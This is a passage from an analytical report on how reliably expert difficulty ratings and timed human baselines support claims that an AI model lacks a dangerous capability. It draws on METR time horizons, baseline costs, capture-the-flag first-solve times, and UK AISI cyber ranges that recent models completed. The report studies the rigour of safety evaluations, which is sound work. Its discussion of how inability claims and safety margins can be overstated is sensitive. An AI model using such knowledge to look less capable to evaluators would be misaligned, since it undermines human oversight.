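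Scatter in the ratings explains this. The tasks with the lowest estimates include many that the developer happened to rate too low, so on average they take longer than estimated. The tasks with the longest actual times also include many that the developer rated too low. An evaluator who has only the ratings must start from the estimates, and so should expect the tasks rated shortest to be the most underrated. METR chose its SWE-bench problems by their annotated band, so scatter probably caused some of the error it found there too.

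Individual estimates can be far off even when the average is about right. *What is known about software effort estimation in 2024* (The Shape of Code, 2024) reports that 68% of estimates fall within a factor of two of the actual time and 95% within a factor of four. A bell curve fitted to those figures would put 80% of estimates within a factor of about 2.4, but it took a fourfold range to cover 80% of METR's estimates for its own tasks.

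The developers' estimates may look more accurate than they were, because an estimate can influence the work. Jørgensen notes that a high estimate can slow people down, since work expands to fill the time available, and that a low one can lead them to lower the quality. Baseliners who don't know the estimate can't adjust to it, so their times are a better test of a rating than a company's records.

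People also struggle to estimate how long work would take under conditions they haven't experienced. METR (2026) cites its early-2025 study, in which people overestimated AI's effect on their task times by 40 percentage points on average. An expert who rates a task for an apprentice, or for someone new to the code, faces a similarly hypothetical question.

### Whether experts are better at ranking tasks

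An expert who can't say how many hours a task takes might still know that it is harder than another. Exam boards have long studied this because they have to decide how many marks a student needs to pass. In the Angoff method, judges estimate what share of barely competent candidates would answer each question correctly, and the board adds up the estimates to set the pass mark. Examiners can then compare the estimates with thousands of students' results.

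*Comparing small-sample equating with Angoff judgement for linking cut-scores on two tests* (Bramley, 2020) reviews evidence that judges are better at ordering questions by difficulty than at estimating how many candidates will get them right. Bramley treats a correlation of 0.6 between judged and actual difficulty as typical. Judges also tend to overestimate the difficulty of easy questions and underestimate the difficulty of hard ones, so their estimates cover too narrow a range.

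The finance estimator also put the five types of task in nearly the right order, with only two neighbouring pairs reversed, but underestimated how much their times differed. The middle estimates ranged from 9 to 14.5 hours, while the average measured times ranged from 7 to 35 hours.

Experts' rankings of difficulty are often poor. Benton (2020), in *How useful is comparative judgement of item difficulty for standard maintaining?*, used a study in which experts compared pairs of maths questions and chose the harder one. The questions came from six exam papers for the GCSE, an English exam for 16-year-olds, and more than 5,000 students had taken each paper. Correlations between the difficulty scale built from the experts' choices and students' results ranged from 0.26 to 0.57. Results from one randomly chosen student were about as informative about difficulty as the experts' combined judgement,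 and results from five students were almost certain to be more informative.

Benton also calculated how well the experts' scale predicted the average mark on each question. The typical error was about 20 percentage points. Guessing that every question was of average difficulty would have given an error of about 22, so the scale improved the predictions very little.

Earlier studies had reported correlations from 0.18 to 0.84, but a high correlation doesn't necessarily mean that experts are good at ranking questions by difficulty. Correlations rise when questions differ more in difficulty, because experts can easily separate the extremes. In Benton's comparison, a study with a correlation of about 0.8 had a typical prediction error of 19 percentage points, compared with 17 for a study with a correlation of 0.18.

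A wide range of task lengths can also inflate the correlation between experts' time estimates and measured times in AI test suites. METR's tasks run from one second to 30 hours, and an expert needs little skill to rank tasks at opposite ends of that range. A high correlation across the whole suite would therefore be weak evidence that experts can order the tasks near a model's limit, which matter most for a claim that the model lacks a capability.

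Software developers are only moderately good at ranking tasks by how long they take. Anthropic compared developers' estimates with tracked times for 1,000 tasks from open-source projects and found a rank correlation of 0.50. If the data roughly follow a bell curve, a developer would put two randomly chosen tasks in the right order about two times out of three.

Experts seem to rank tasks somewhat better than they estimate times, but a ranking has no units. It can show that a model fails at harder tasks than its predecessor did, but not whether the model is a factor of two or twenty below a threshold. The evaluator needs measured times for at least some of the tasks to determine that gap.

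### Panels, feedback and worked examples

Asking more experts helps if they work independently. Jørgensen concludes that the average of several estimates is usually more accurate than most of the individual estimates, especially when the estimators differ in background and method. In "planning poker", for example, developers reveal their estimates at the same time so nobody can follow a colleague's number, and then discuss them.

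The Shape of Code reports that individual developers tend to estimate consistently too high or too low, and *Software Effort Estimation* (Moløkken and Jørgensen, 2003) also describes an optimism bias that varies in size between experts. If one person rates every task, as in FrontierFinance, that person's bias affects the whole set. A panel averages out such differences between people, but not a mistake that all its members make, such as picturing a worker who knows the code better than the real one would.

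Judges' errors don't necessarily cancel out over a whole test either. Benton randomly split the GCSE paper with the most questions into two halves, 100 times. In 28 of the splits, the half that the experts considered harder was actually easier. He also cites a study by Ofqual, England's exam regulator, in which judges rated questions from two exam boards as equally difficult, but one board's questions were harder. An evaluator who combines tasks from several authors could introduce the same kind of bias.

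Bramley simulated how well judges of differing accuracy could carry a pass mark from one 60-mark test to another. With a typical correlation of 0.6, they came within one mark of the correct pass mark about half the time and missed it by at least three marks about a quarter of the time. With a correlation of 0.9, which he considers very optimistic, they came within one mark 75 to 80% of the time. Testing a random sample of 90 students on each paper came within one mark 60 to 70% of the time. The simulations assumed that judges had no overall bias and did not compress the scale, so real judges would probably do worse.

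Exam boards also give judges feedback. *The influence of performance data on awarders estimates in Angoff awarding meetings* describes a procedure in which judges first make estimates at home, then discuss them and see what percentage of candidates answered each question correctly. Discussion tends to make judges' estimates agree more with one another, but not necessarily with the candidates' results. The percentages are more informative, but someone evaluating an AI model can provide the equivalent only after people have attempted the tasks, which ratings were meant to make unnecessary.

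Jørgensen finds that records of similar past projects make estimates more accurate, but someone must have noted how long those projects took. He finds that checklists of easily forgotten activities also help. Developers' accuracy doesn't seem to improve with practice alone, according to The Shape of Code.

Estimators who know a client's budget or expectations unknowingly shift their estimates towards those figures, and even calling a project "small and simple" can mislead them. Jørgensen found no reliable way to undo this effect, so evaluators should collect ratings before the experts learn how the model performed or where the threshold lies. The ranges experts give around their estimates are consistently too narrow, so they can't replace data on past errors.

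### Typical errors and the shortage of long tasks

Across these studies, experts more often underestimate than overestimate how long work takes. The average error over a set of tasks or projects is usually modest. Software projects overran by about 30% and the finance tasks by almost 50%, while the APEX-Agents tasks took about 20% less time than estimated. An estimate for a single task is often wrong by a factor of two, and sometimes by four or more, in either direction. The average error for short SWE-bench problems was much larger, at 8.4-fold, but it comes from only four tasks, so it is neither typical nor a safe upper limit.

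Most of this evidence concerns short tasks, while the capability thresholds that worry developers often involve days or weeks of work. The public software datasets rarely include tasks longer than a few hours. Of the six long-task benchmarks that Krumdick and colleagues list, only FrontierFinance and APEX-Agents have both estimated and measured times. GDPval and Toolathlon have only estimates, and LongCLI-Bench and RE-Bench have only measured times or a fixed time limit.

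The ten FrontierFinance tasks are therefore almost the only direct evidence of how accurate time estimates are for AI test tasks that take a professional more than a working day. All ten come from one field, and one person made all the estimates. Records of whole software projects cover longer periods, but Jørgensen knows of no good method for estimating the largest projects, with which companies have the least relevant experience. For an attack that would take a skilled team several weeks, a developer has almost no measured errors to help judge how far off an expert's estimate might be.

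## What timed baselines cost and how far they can be trusted

Timing skilled people is the obvious remedy for unreliable difficulty ratings, but it is expensive for long tasks, where ratings have been tested least. The times also contain errors, and some of these exaggerate the safety margin, as underrating a task's difficulty does.

### How METR times a task

METR recruits baseliners by open advertisement. Its *Contractor Software Engineers* offers remote part-time work at $100 an hour and requires no formal credentials. Applicants instead do a paid sample task, which METR expects to take between 15 minutes and eight hours. METR then tries to give people tasks that suit their skills, although Kwa and colleagues doubt that it always succeeds.

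During the recorded attempts, baseliners can search the internet but can't use language models, and the clock stops when they take a break. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If a task has no successful baseline, METR's staff estimate its length from less formal test runs or from similar tasks that people have finished. Some tasks have estimated lengths because the people who tried them failed, and those tasks may well be harder than estimated.

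Most of the longer tasks in the 2025 study came from HCAST, a suite covering software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Baseliners made roughly 460 attempts at the 97 HCAST tasks in the study and succeeded 286 times (62%). METR had to estimate the length of 21 of these tasks, so the other 76 averaged just under four successes each. Based on METR's figures for how much single baselines vary, the mean of four baselines should fall within a factor of about 1.7 of the true time on 80% of tasks.

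METR's 66 shortest tasks each had a single step and took under a minute. Its own employees did them in a web application built for precise timing, because the usual set-up can add tens of seconds. They succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts.

The longest tasks with human data came from RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research problems. *RE-Bench*, by Wijk, Lin and colleagues, reports 71 attempts by 61 experts, who had eight hours per attempt to get the best score they could. Experts made some progress in 82% of attempts and matched or beat the designers' own solution in 24%. Kwa and colleagues recorded these tasks as eight hours long and counted a model as successful if it reached the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. METR chose the eight-hour limit, so it doesn't show how long anyone would need to finish.

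The RE-Bench experts could also use AI tools, which may have raised their scores. A model's failure to match them is therefore weaker evidence that it would fall short of people working alone.

### The price of long tasks

On top of the hourly rate, METR's advertisement offers everyone who succeeds a bonus of $50 for each hour that baseliners take on average. The fastest person gets a further $100 for each of those hours. At the advertised hourly rate, the 2,529 hours in the 2025 study would have cost about $253,000 before bonuses. The actual cost was probably lower, since METR had recently raised its pay. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, recalls that the HCAST baselines cost between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. He thought creating the tasks still cost more than timing people on them, but that timing would become "pretty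 expensive" for work lasting weeks or months.

The table applies the advertised pay to a single task, assuming that METR wants three successful baselines and that every attempt, including failures, takes the task's typical time.

| Length of task | Cost if half of attempts succeed | Cost if a quarter succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $850 | $1,450 |
| 8 hours | $6,800 | $11,600 |
| 40 hours | $34,000 | $58,000 |
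| 167 hours (one working month) | $142,000 | $242,000 |

The right-hand column is often more realistic for long tasks, because people fail them more often. Neither column includes recruitment, computing or the staff time to check recordings. A month-long task also occupies each baseliner for at least a month, and the best models' time horizons grow by about a quarter in that time at the fastest doubling rate METR has published.

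These costs help explain a gap in METR's data. In January 2026 METR increased the number of tasks estimated to take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but the number with measured human times fell from six to five. At the prices in the table, timing people on the other 26 would have cost at least $177,000. If only a quarter of attempts succeeded, it would have cost about $302,000, which is more than the whole 2025 study spent on hourly pay.

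METR may have measured fewer than five finishing times at this length. The earlier suite had six tasks this long, and Kwa and colleagues assigned a length of eight hours to the same number of RE-Bench tasks. If these are the same six tasks, METR had human scores for them but no measured finishing times.

Estimates of how long humans take still appear to matter most for the longest tasks. When Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November 2026, they added tasks "estimated to take humans far longer" than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

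METR has also estimated how much human work goes into long research efforts. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's study of a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately asked an AI model to estimate the work behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of human work for each 1% gain in speed, though METR calls the figure very uncertain. Most of the contributors' time had gone into ideas that didn't work. An expert who rates a task by reading its finished solution could easily miss that effort.

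### What happens when the failures are left out

METR's task times leave out the people who failed, which makes models look weaker than they are. In the invented password task, for example, three professionals succeeded after 1.5, 3 and 6 hours, one gave up after four hours and one ran out of time after eight. METR's method uses only the three successes and gives a task time of three hours. Rein mentions an alternative from medicine, survival analysis, which also uses the fact that someone who stopped after four hours would have needed more than four.

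A common form of survival analysis tracks the share of people who have not yet finished. When the first person succeeds at 1.5 hours, that share falls from 100% to 80%. At three hours, one of the remaining four succeeds, which leaves 60%. One person gives up at four hours, so only two are still working when one of them succeeds at six hours. That halves the share to 30%. The estimated median time to finish is therefore six hours, twice METR's figure.

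With the capability threshold at eight hours, including the failures reduces the safety margin from 2.7 to 1.3. Estimating six hours means assuming that the person who gave up would have done as well as those who carried on, but people who quit are often stuck, so even six hours may be too short. With only five people, the estimate is also very uncertain.

The threshold figure can have the same bias. If the eight hours also reflect only people who succeed, correcting both figures might leave the margin about the same. A developer should count failures the same way in both figures.

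METR's bonuses probably made the problem worse by rewarding people for giving up early. Suppose a task takes baseliners two hours on average, and success earns a $100 bonus under the advertised scheme. Someone who is stuck and thinks four more hours would give them a 50% chance of success can expect to earn $12.50 in bonus per extra hour. A new two-hour task with the same odds offers $25 an hour, plus a chance at the prize for the fastest time. Quitting is therefore the sensible choice, but it rules out a possible slow success that would have lengthened the recorded time.

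When baseliners quit early, the human success rate falls, so a model has to do worse before a developer can call it weaker than the baseliners. A pay scheme that encourages early quitting can therefore make a direct comparison of success rates too hard to support, even though it makes a claim based on task times too easy to support.

Other errors lengthen the recorded times, which makes an inability claim safer. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer, so a ten-minute task might contain only two and a half minutes of real work. This overhead matters less as tasks get longer, so it does little to offset the missing failures among long tasks.

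### Which human?

The largest differences come from who is timed. The table shows the four issues for which Kwa and colleagues timed both a maintainer of METR's code and an outside contractor.

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 16 |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 6 |
| 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min | 14 |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 19 |

The sample is tiny, and the contractors' work was sometimes worse than the maintainers'. On issue 8, the contractor's solution still needed changes before the maintainers could accept it. But no plausible correction would make the two groups' times similar.

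Issue 11 required adding simple comments to ten files. The AI agents failed all of their roughly 30 attempts at it. Using the maintainer's time, a developer could report that its model can't do a five-minute task and that an eight-hour threshold is 96 times longer. Using the contractor's time, the threshold is about five times longer than the task. Across all the issues, the agents' success rates roughly matched what Kwa and colleagues would have predicted from the contractors' times, but the maintainers' times predicted them poorly.

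Whether using contractors' times makes an inability claim safer depends on whose time the eight-hour threshold refers to. If it means eight hours for an insider who knows the target system, timing outsiders on the proxy tasks overstates the model's ability, which is cautious. If it means eight hours for an outside attacker, the developer needs outsiders' times for the proxy tasks too, because insiders' times would understate the model's ability and give false reassurance.

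An evaluator has to decide which group the times should represent before recruiting anyone. Applying a standard correction afterwards wouldn't work, because the ratio varied more than threefold across just four issues. Choosing the group after seeing the results would also let a developer pick whichever one gave the larger margin. METR's call for new tasks, *Bounty*, defines the group in advance for coding work. It requests the time needed by a "decent engineer" who earns $100 to $200 an hour and knows the programming language but not the particular code.

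That description still leaves out experience. Rein gives the example of a short script to process a data file, which might take an experienced data scientist a few minutes and a more junior one 15 to 30 minutes. METR wants its times to be those of people who would plausibly do such work in real life, since times from people picked at random would mean little.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein, objected that timing people who already have the relevant expertise can hide how hard a task is. Multiplying two-digit numbers by hand and solving a certain kind of differential equation might each take a few minutes for people who know how, but far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein replied that METR leaves expertise out deliberately, to measure something closer to the number of steps a task requires. That makes sense for tracking how well models handle long projects. For a threshold about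 helping novices, it leaves out much of the danger, because a model that supplies rare expertise is recorded only as having passed a short task.

Witkin complains in *Against the METR graph* that METR's results depend on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. The direction of any bias isn't obvious. Kwa and colleagues think their baseliners are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which shortens the times, but the baseliners also know less about each task than an employee would, which lengthens them. METR judges that its times probably overestimate how long an expert would take in their normal job. If so, its figures are cautious for a threat from well-informed experts. They are less informative about an apprentice or a data analyst, because METR hasn't timed people like that.

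The time limit also needs to be set in advance, because it can determine whether experts or AI agents score higher. When Wijk and colleagues gave both groups two hours for each RE-Bench problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent.

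### Reporting standards and what they would cost

Many other evaluators' baselines have similar weaknesses. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of general-purpose AI models and concluded that the methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to reliably measure differences between people and AI. Their main worry is unsupported claims that models outperform humans, but a poor baseline can also make a model look weaker than it is.

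Wei and colleagues turned recommendations from measurement theory into a checklist for designing, carrying out and reporting a baseline. Researchers can use it to plan their own studies and to judge other people's.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to report how many people took part in a human baseline, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. It also asks for the resources participants could use, statistics on their performance, and any differences between the human test and the model's. Such differences matter in RE-Bench, for example, where readers need to know that the people had AI tools.

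Good documentation costs little compared with the baselining, so a developer has little excuse for leaving it out, but a large enough sample is expensive. To estimate within ten percentage points what share of a group can solve a task, an evaluator needs about 96 people. For one eight-hour task, that would cost roughly $77,000 in hourly pay at METR's rate. Even a margin of 20 points would take 24 people and about $19,000. Kwa and colleagues say they used only the successful attempts partly because it would have been difficult in practice to collect enough attempts to work out how success depends on time for each task.

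*STREAM (ChemBio)* allows a developer without a human baseline to explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and offer another point of comparison, such as expert judgement, as long as it describes how it obtained the judgements. This is a reasonable reporting rule, but a good explanation of why nobody timed the tasks doesn't make the ratings more accurate, so a developer with a small safety margin still can't support its claim that the model lacks the capability.

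### One human success

The cheapest useful measurement is to have one person solve the task. A model's failure is evidence of inability only if the task is possible. The instructions may leave out something essential, a file may be missing, or the scoring program may reject correct answers. A difficulty rating won't reveal these problems if the expert assumes the task works as intended.

Kwa and colleagues made sure that each task in their suite had been completed by at least one person. Many of these people were METR staff or worked under looser conditions, so their times did not count as baselines, but their success showed that the tasks could be done. For the very short tasks, METR was stricter and dropped any that more than one baseliner failed. That removed five of the original 71, even though each was meant to be a single simple step.

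If half of attempts succeed, an evaluator needs two attempts on average to get one success. For an eight-hour task, two attempts cost $1,600 in hourly pay at METR's rate, compared with $4,800 for three successes. The evaluator can save more by checking only the tasks that every model fails, because a legitimate success by any model proves that a task is solvable.

The person attempting a task should have the same instructions and tools as the model and shouldn't know the solution, because a task's author can easily fill in a missing step without noticing. Even then, one success doesn't prove that the task is sound. People had solved the tasks in METR's original suite at least once, but in its January 2026 revision METR still removed 15 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others, generally because the descriptions were confusing, the scoring had errors or models could get credit without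 doing the work.

Timing the successful attempt can also show that an expert badly underrated a task's difficulty. Suppose an expert rates a task at 30 minutes and a suitable person takes four hours. If the rating were right, there would be less than a 1% chance of a time that long, given the usual scatter in METR's single baselines. The evaluator should then stop relying on the rating, although finding out how long the task typically takes would require more attempts. A time close to 30 minutes would be weaker evidence that the rating is right, because that person may have been unusually quick and others might have failed.

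## Cybersecurity tasks: ratings, timed experts and trials with participants

Evaluators can get human solve times from hacking competitions without paying for them. Many teams attempt the same capture-the-flag challenges, and the organisers record when each team submits a flag. Evaluators often measure a challenge's difficulty by its first-solve time, which is how long the fastest team took. Like a timed baseline, this figure comes from people who solved the task, but it reflects only the fastest team, while most inability claims concern ordinary professionals or novices.

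### What first-solve times measure

The best-known source of first-solve times is Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from competitions around the world, whose times range from two minutes to 25 hours. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) lists Cybench among the benchmarks that use these times as their human baseline.

Even if all the teams are equally good, the fastest of many will finish much sooner than a typical team. Suppose the logarithms of the teams' times follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. Then

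fastest time ≈ typical time × e^(−s·k)

where k is how many standard deviations below the average the lowest of the values usually falls. It is about 1.5 for ten teams, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. METR's single baselines had a standard deviation of 0.78. With that spread, the fastest of ten teams would take about 30% of the typical time, the fastest of 100 about a seventh, and the fastest of 1,000 about a twelfth.

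The gap in real competitions is probably wider, because the winners tend to be unusually skilled and a team can put several people on one challenge. Four people who solve a challenge together in an hour have done four hours of work. But a team may also work on several challenges, so its time for one can include hours spent on others.

A standard correction wouldn't fix this, because competitions differ in how many teams enter and how good they are. Two equally hard challenges will have different first-solve times if 50 teams entered one competition and 1,000 entered the other.

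First-solve times therefore make the safety margin look larger than it is, by a factor of about seven with 100 equal teams, unless the capability threshold also refers to elite teams.

### From six minutes to three hours

Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, applied METR's method to hacking. Peters, a software engineer who paid for the project personally, used 552 tasks from five sets. Only the 40 Cybench challenges had first-solve times from competitions. Peters did some very short terminal tasks by hand and estimated the times for the rest, relying heavily on an AI model for the longer ones. For 150 other hacking challenges, Peters used Cybench tasks as reference points, so any bias in the first-solve times carried over to them.

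The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% time horizon of six minutes, about a tenth of METR's figure for software tasks. Peters suggested that the elite teams' speed could account for much of the difference. Hacking may also be harder for models because a single wrong step can ruin an attack without producing a useful error message. The test conditions were also strict, with one attempt per task and at most 25 tool uses. Some tasks in the existing benchmarks turned out to be impossible, and requiring a first-solve time for each task would have excluded them.

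In November 2025, Peters's *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025) announced a larger study with Jack Payne. They planned to pay a security professional for time estimates, check these against first-solve times, run each model three to five times per task, and add tasks based on vulnerabilities in real software. The work led to a new non-profit, Lyptus Research, which published the results in 2026. According to Clark's *Import AI 452* (2026), the study covered 291 tasks and involved ten offensive security professionals. Two models from February 2026, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, had 50% horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours.

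That is more than 30 times the earlier figure, but the models were eight to ten months newer. Lyptus found that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, progress accounts for roughly a threefold increase, which would put the best mid-2025 models at about an hour on Lyptus's scale. But the two newest models were above the trend, so the mid-2025 figure may have been lower. If the newest models were at twice the trend, it would be about half an hour. On these estimates, the change in method would account for a factor of five to ten.

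Better difficulty data can explain only part of that factor, because Lyptus also let the models use more tokens, the units of text a model processes. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the three-hour figures came from a budget of two million tokens. With ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. A change in token budget can therefore shift the measured horizon as much as a serious rating error.

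Lyptus also tested o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the models in Peters's first study, although Clark gives no separate horizons for them. A researcher could isolate the effect of the difficulty data by fitting the curve twice to the same set of results for these models, first with the old task times and then with the new ones. This would take little work because Lyptus has published its data.

The task times changed considerably. The table compares Peters's ranges with those in an unsigned summary of the Lyptus study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*.

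| Task set | Range in Peters's study | Range in Lyptus's study |
|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench (terminal commands) | 1 to 30 seconds | 5 seconds to 5.6 minutes |
| NL2Bash (terminal commands) | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | 9.5 seconds to 18.3 minutes |
| InterCode-CTF (beginners' challenges) | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | 4.5 to 41.3 minutes |
| NYU CTF (university challenges) | 2 minutes to 6 hours | 35.4 minutes to 6.8 hours |
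| Cybench (professional challenges) | 2 minutes to 25 hours | 37.4 minutes to 6.3 hours |

The shortest time in every set rose, by a factor of between two and 27. The longest times rose less in most sets, and in Cybench the maximum fell to a quarter of its earlier value. Lyptus used fewer tasks from these sets, so it may have left out some of the shortest and longest ones. Still, the pattern resembles the one in METR's check of SWE-bench, where annotators had underrated the shortest tasks most.

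The two studies also found very different long-term trends. Peters found a doubling time of about five months for models since 2019, while Lyptus found 9.8 months. Over the 67 months between GPT-2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the first rate implies growth of about 11,000-fold and the second only about 115-fold. Underrated short tasks may have made Peters's trend too steep, as with SWE-bench, and the choice of models and tasks may also explain some of the difference.

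For an inability claim, the size of the horizon matters more than its history. If the threshold is eight hours of professional work, a six-minute horizon leaves an 80-fold safety margin and a one-hour horizon leaves an eightfold one. At Lyptus's recent doubling time, these margins would last three years and about 17 months, respectively.

### What ten professionals cost

The participants were a small part of the study's budget. In Manifund's *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, Peters puts the cost of the cyber work at about $70,000, including about $50,000 for salaries, $10,000 for the expert participants and $10,000 for running the models. The project needed further funding because it ran longer than planned.

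Ten thousand dollars is not enough to test people on all 291 tasks. Lyptus Research's recruiting notice, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, offered up to $100 an hour. At that rate, the money pays for 100 hours, or about 20 minutes per task. According to the unsigned summary, the tasks based on real vulnerabilities took more than two hours each, so 100 hours would have covered at most about 40 of them. Volunteers and people on lower rates could have added some hours, but the times for most tasks were probably estimates. Clark describes the data as completion transcripts and time estimates "calibrated by 10 offensive cybersecurity professionals", but doesn't say how many tasks they completed.

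Even estimates of this kind may be much better than Peters's earlier ones. The professionals knew the work, and their own attempts gave them measured times to compare with other tasks. Longer tasks were the hardest for someone outside the field to judge, and Peters had relied more on AI for those.

Pay is one reason why evaluators struggle to recruit people who can solve the hardest tasks. Lin and colleagues cite average earnings of about $125,000 a year for penetration testers, whom organisations hire to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. That is about $60 an hour, but the people evaluators need can probably earn far more, so even $100 an hour may not attract them. Lin and colleagues paid each of their ten participants a flat $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours, which comes to as much as $200 an hour. They recruited through personal referrals, security communities and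 professional organisations.

Specialisation further shrinks the pool of qualified experts. Lyptus Research offered tasks matched to each person's skills, because an expert in cryptography may be little better than a beginner at analysing compiled programs. If ten recruits divide evenly among four specialities, only two or three are qualified to attempt each task. An evaluator who wants three successful completion times would need about six qualified people if half of attempts fail.

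Long tasks take more time than most working professionals can spare. The notice listed a commitment of at least six to 12 hours and up to 30 or more for people whose skills fit well. Someone who gives 12 hours can attempt one task that takes a full working day, or a dozen that take an hour each. Six attempts at a 20-hour simulated attack would take 120 hours and cost $12,000 at $100 an hour, more than Lyptus spent on all its participants.

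### The UK institute's task suite

A government budget has let the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) time more people, but AISI still relies on ratings for most of its tasks. It has 96 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding vulnerabilities or breaking weak cryptography. It uses 70 of them for comparisons over time, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* divides those 70 into four tiers.

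| Tier | Experience a person would need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | Roughly 1–3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

The institute's December 2025 trends report set the apprentice tier lower, at under a year, so the label's meaning can vary even within one institute.

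AISI also assigns each task a completion time, but it has the least evidence for the longest tasks. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, with the longest taking 12, and few people have attempted any of those six.

Timing more people on those six tasks would make their lengths more certain, but six tasks would still be too few for a strong inability claim. If the six were a random sample of tasks that long and a model failed them all, it might still be able to solve up to 39% of such tasks, at the 95% confidence level, because a model that could solve 39% of them would fail all six about one time in 20. An evaluator would need about 59 failures with no successes to lower that limit to 5%.

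The measured rate of progress has changed faster than human task times could. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the institute cut its estimate of the doubling time from eight months to 4.7. The later estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out. A 14-fold safety margin would last about 30 months at the earlier rate and 18 at the later one. Even a developer that had measured its margin perfectly in November would have had to conclude in February that the margin would run out a year sooner than expected.

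The later figure is close to Lyptus's 5.7 months and to the 4.2 months that AISI calculates from METR's software results. These groups used different tasks and human times, so the similar figures suggest that recent growth rates don't depend much on any one set of ratings.

AISI's horizons also understate what the models can do, because AISI stops each attempt at 2.5 million tokens. The limit keeps results comparable over time, and without it the success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. But a claim that a model lacks a capability has to hold for an attacker who uses more tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on longer simulated attacks and found that performance rose with the computing power used per attempt, with no sign of levelling off.

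### When the longest tasks became too easy

By May 2026 the suite could no longer show what the best models were unable to do. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt within the token limit. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. Correcting the tasks' lengths wouldn't help, because showing that a model lacks a capability requires tasks that it fails.

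Ratings by tier lost their usefulness just as quickly. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts. Irregular, a security company, reports a similar jump in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, on tasks it rates with its own scoring framework. Leading models scored near zero on the hard tier until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. In early 2025, a developer could have truthfully said that its model failed nearly all expert-level work, whether or not the experts had correctly estimated how long the tasks take. Within a year, that would have been false for the newest models.

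The ratings could still support claims about weaker models that failed many of the tasks. This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because users can remove their safeguards and the developer can't recall them. AISI found that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That comparison doesn't need accurate human times, because all the models attempted the same tasks. It does imply that a claim of inability about the best open-weight models will soon be out of date, because they may be able to do tasks about half a year after the leading closed models first manage them.

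To find the limits of the strongest models, AISI turned to cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attacker has to complete many steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. In April 2026 it reported that Mythos Preview had completed this range in three of ten attempts but had failed to complete Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure is little evidence of whether it could attack the equipment itself.

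By May, a newer version of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. A claim based on the first result would have held for about a month, and errors in the human times were not why it failed. The expiry dates that developers calculate for their next models can therefore also apply to updates of the current model.

AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no attack route planted by its designers. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the range's research systems without human help. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed every time.

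Such a test is harder to rate than an ordinary challenge because the expert has no intended solution to read. The models' running times don't show how long a person would need, and they vary widely between models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra on the same task.

Evaluators need difficulty ratings less when the test closely resembles the attack they fear. If a model can't break into a realistic copy of a well-defended network, the failure is relevant whether the work would take a person 30 hours or 300. Zero Energy is less realistic than that, because it had automated protection but no people responding to the attack, and its systems lacked recent security updates. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal services that AISI had meant to block. These conditions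 made the attack easier, so they weaken the evidence that the Astra models could defeat a real organisation. They don't weaken the evidence from GPT-5.6 Sol's failures in the same way, although Help Net Security notes that better tools, larger budgets or a person guiding the model could improve results.

### A trial that was out of date before publication

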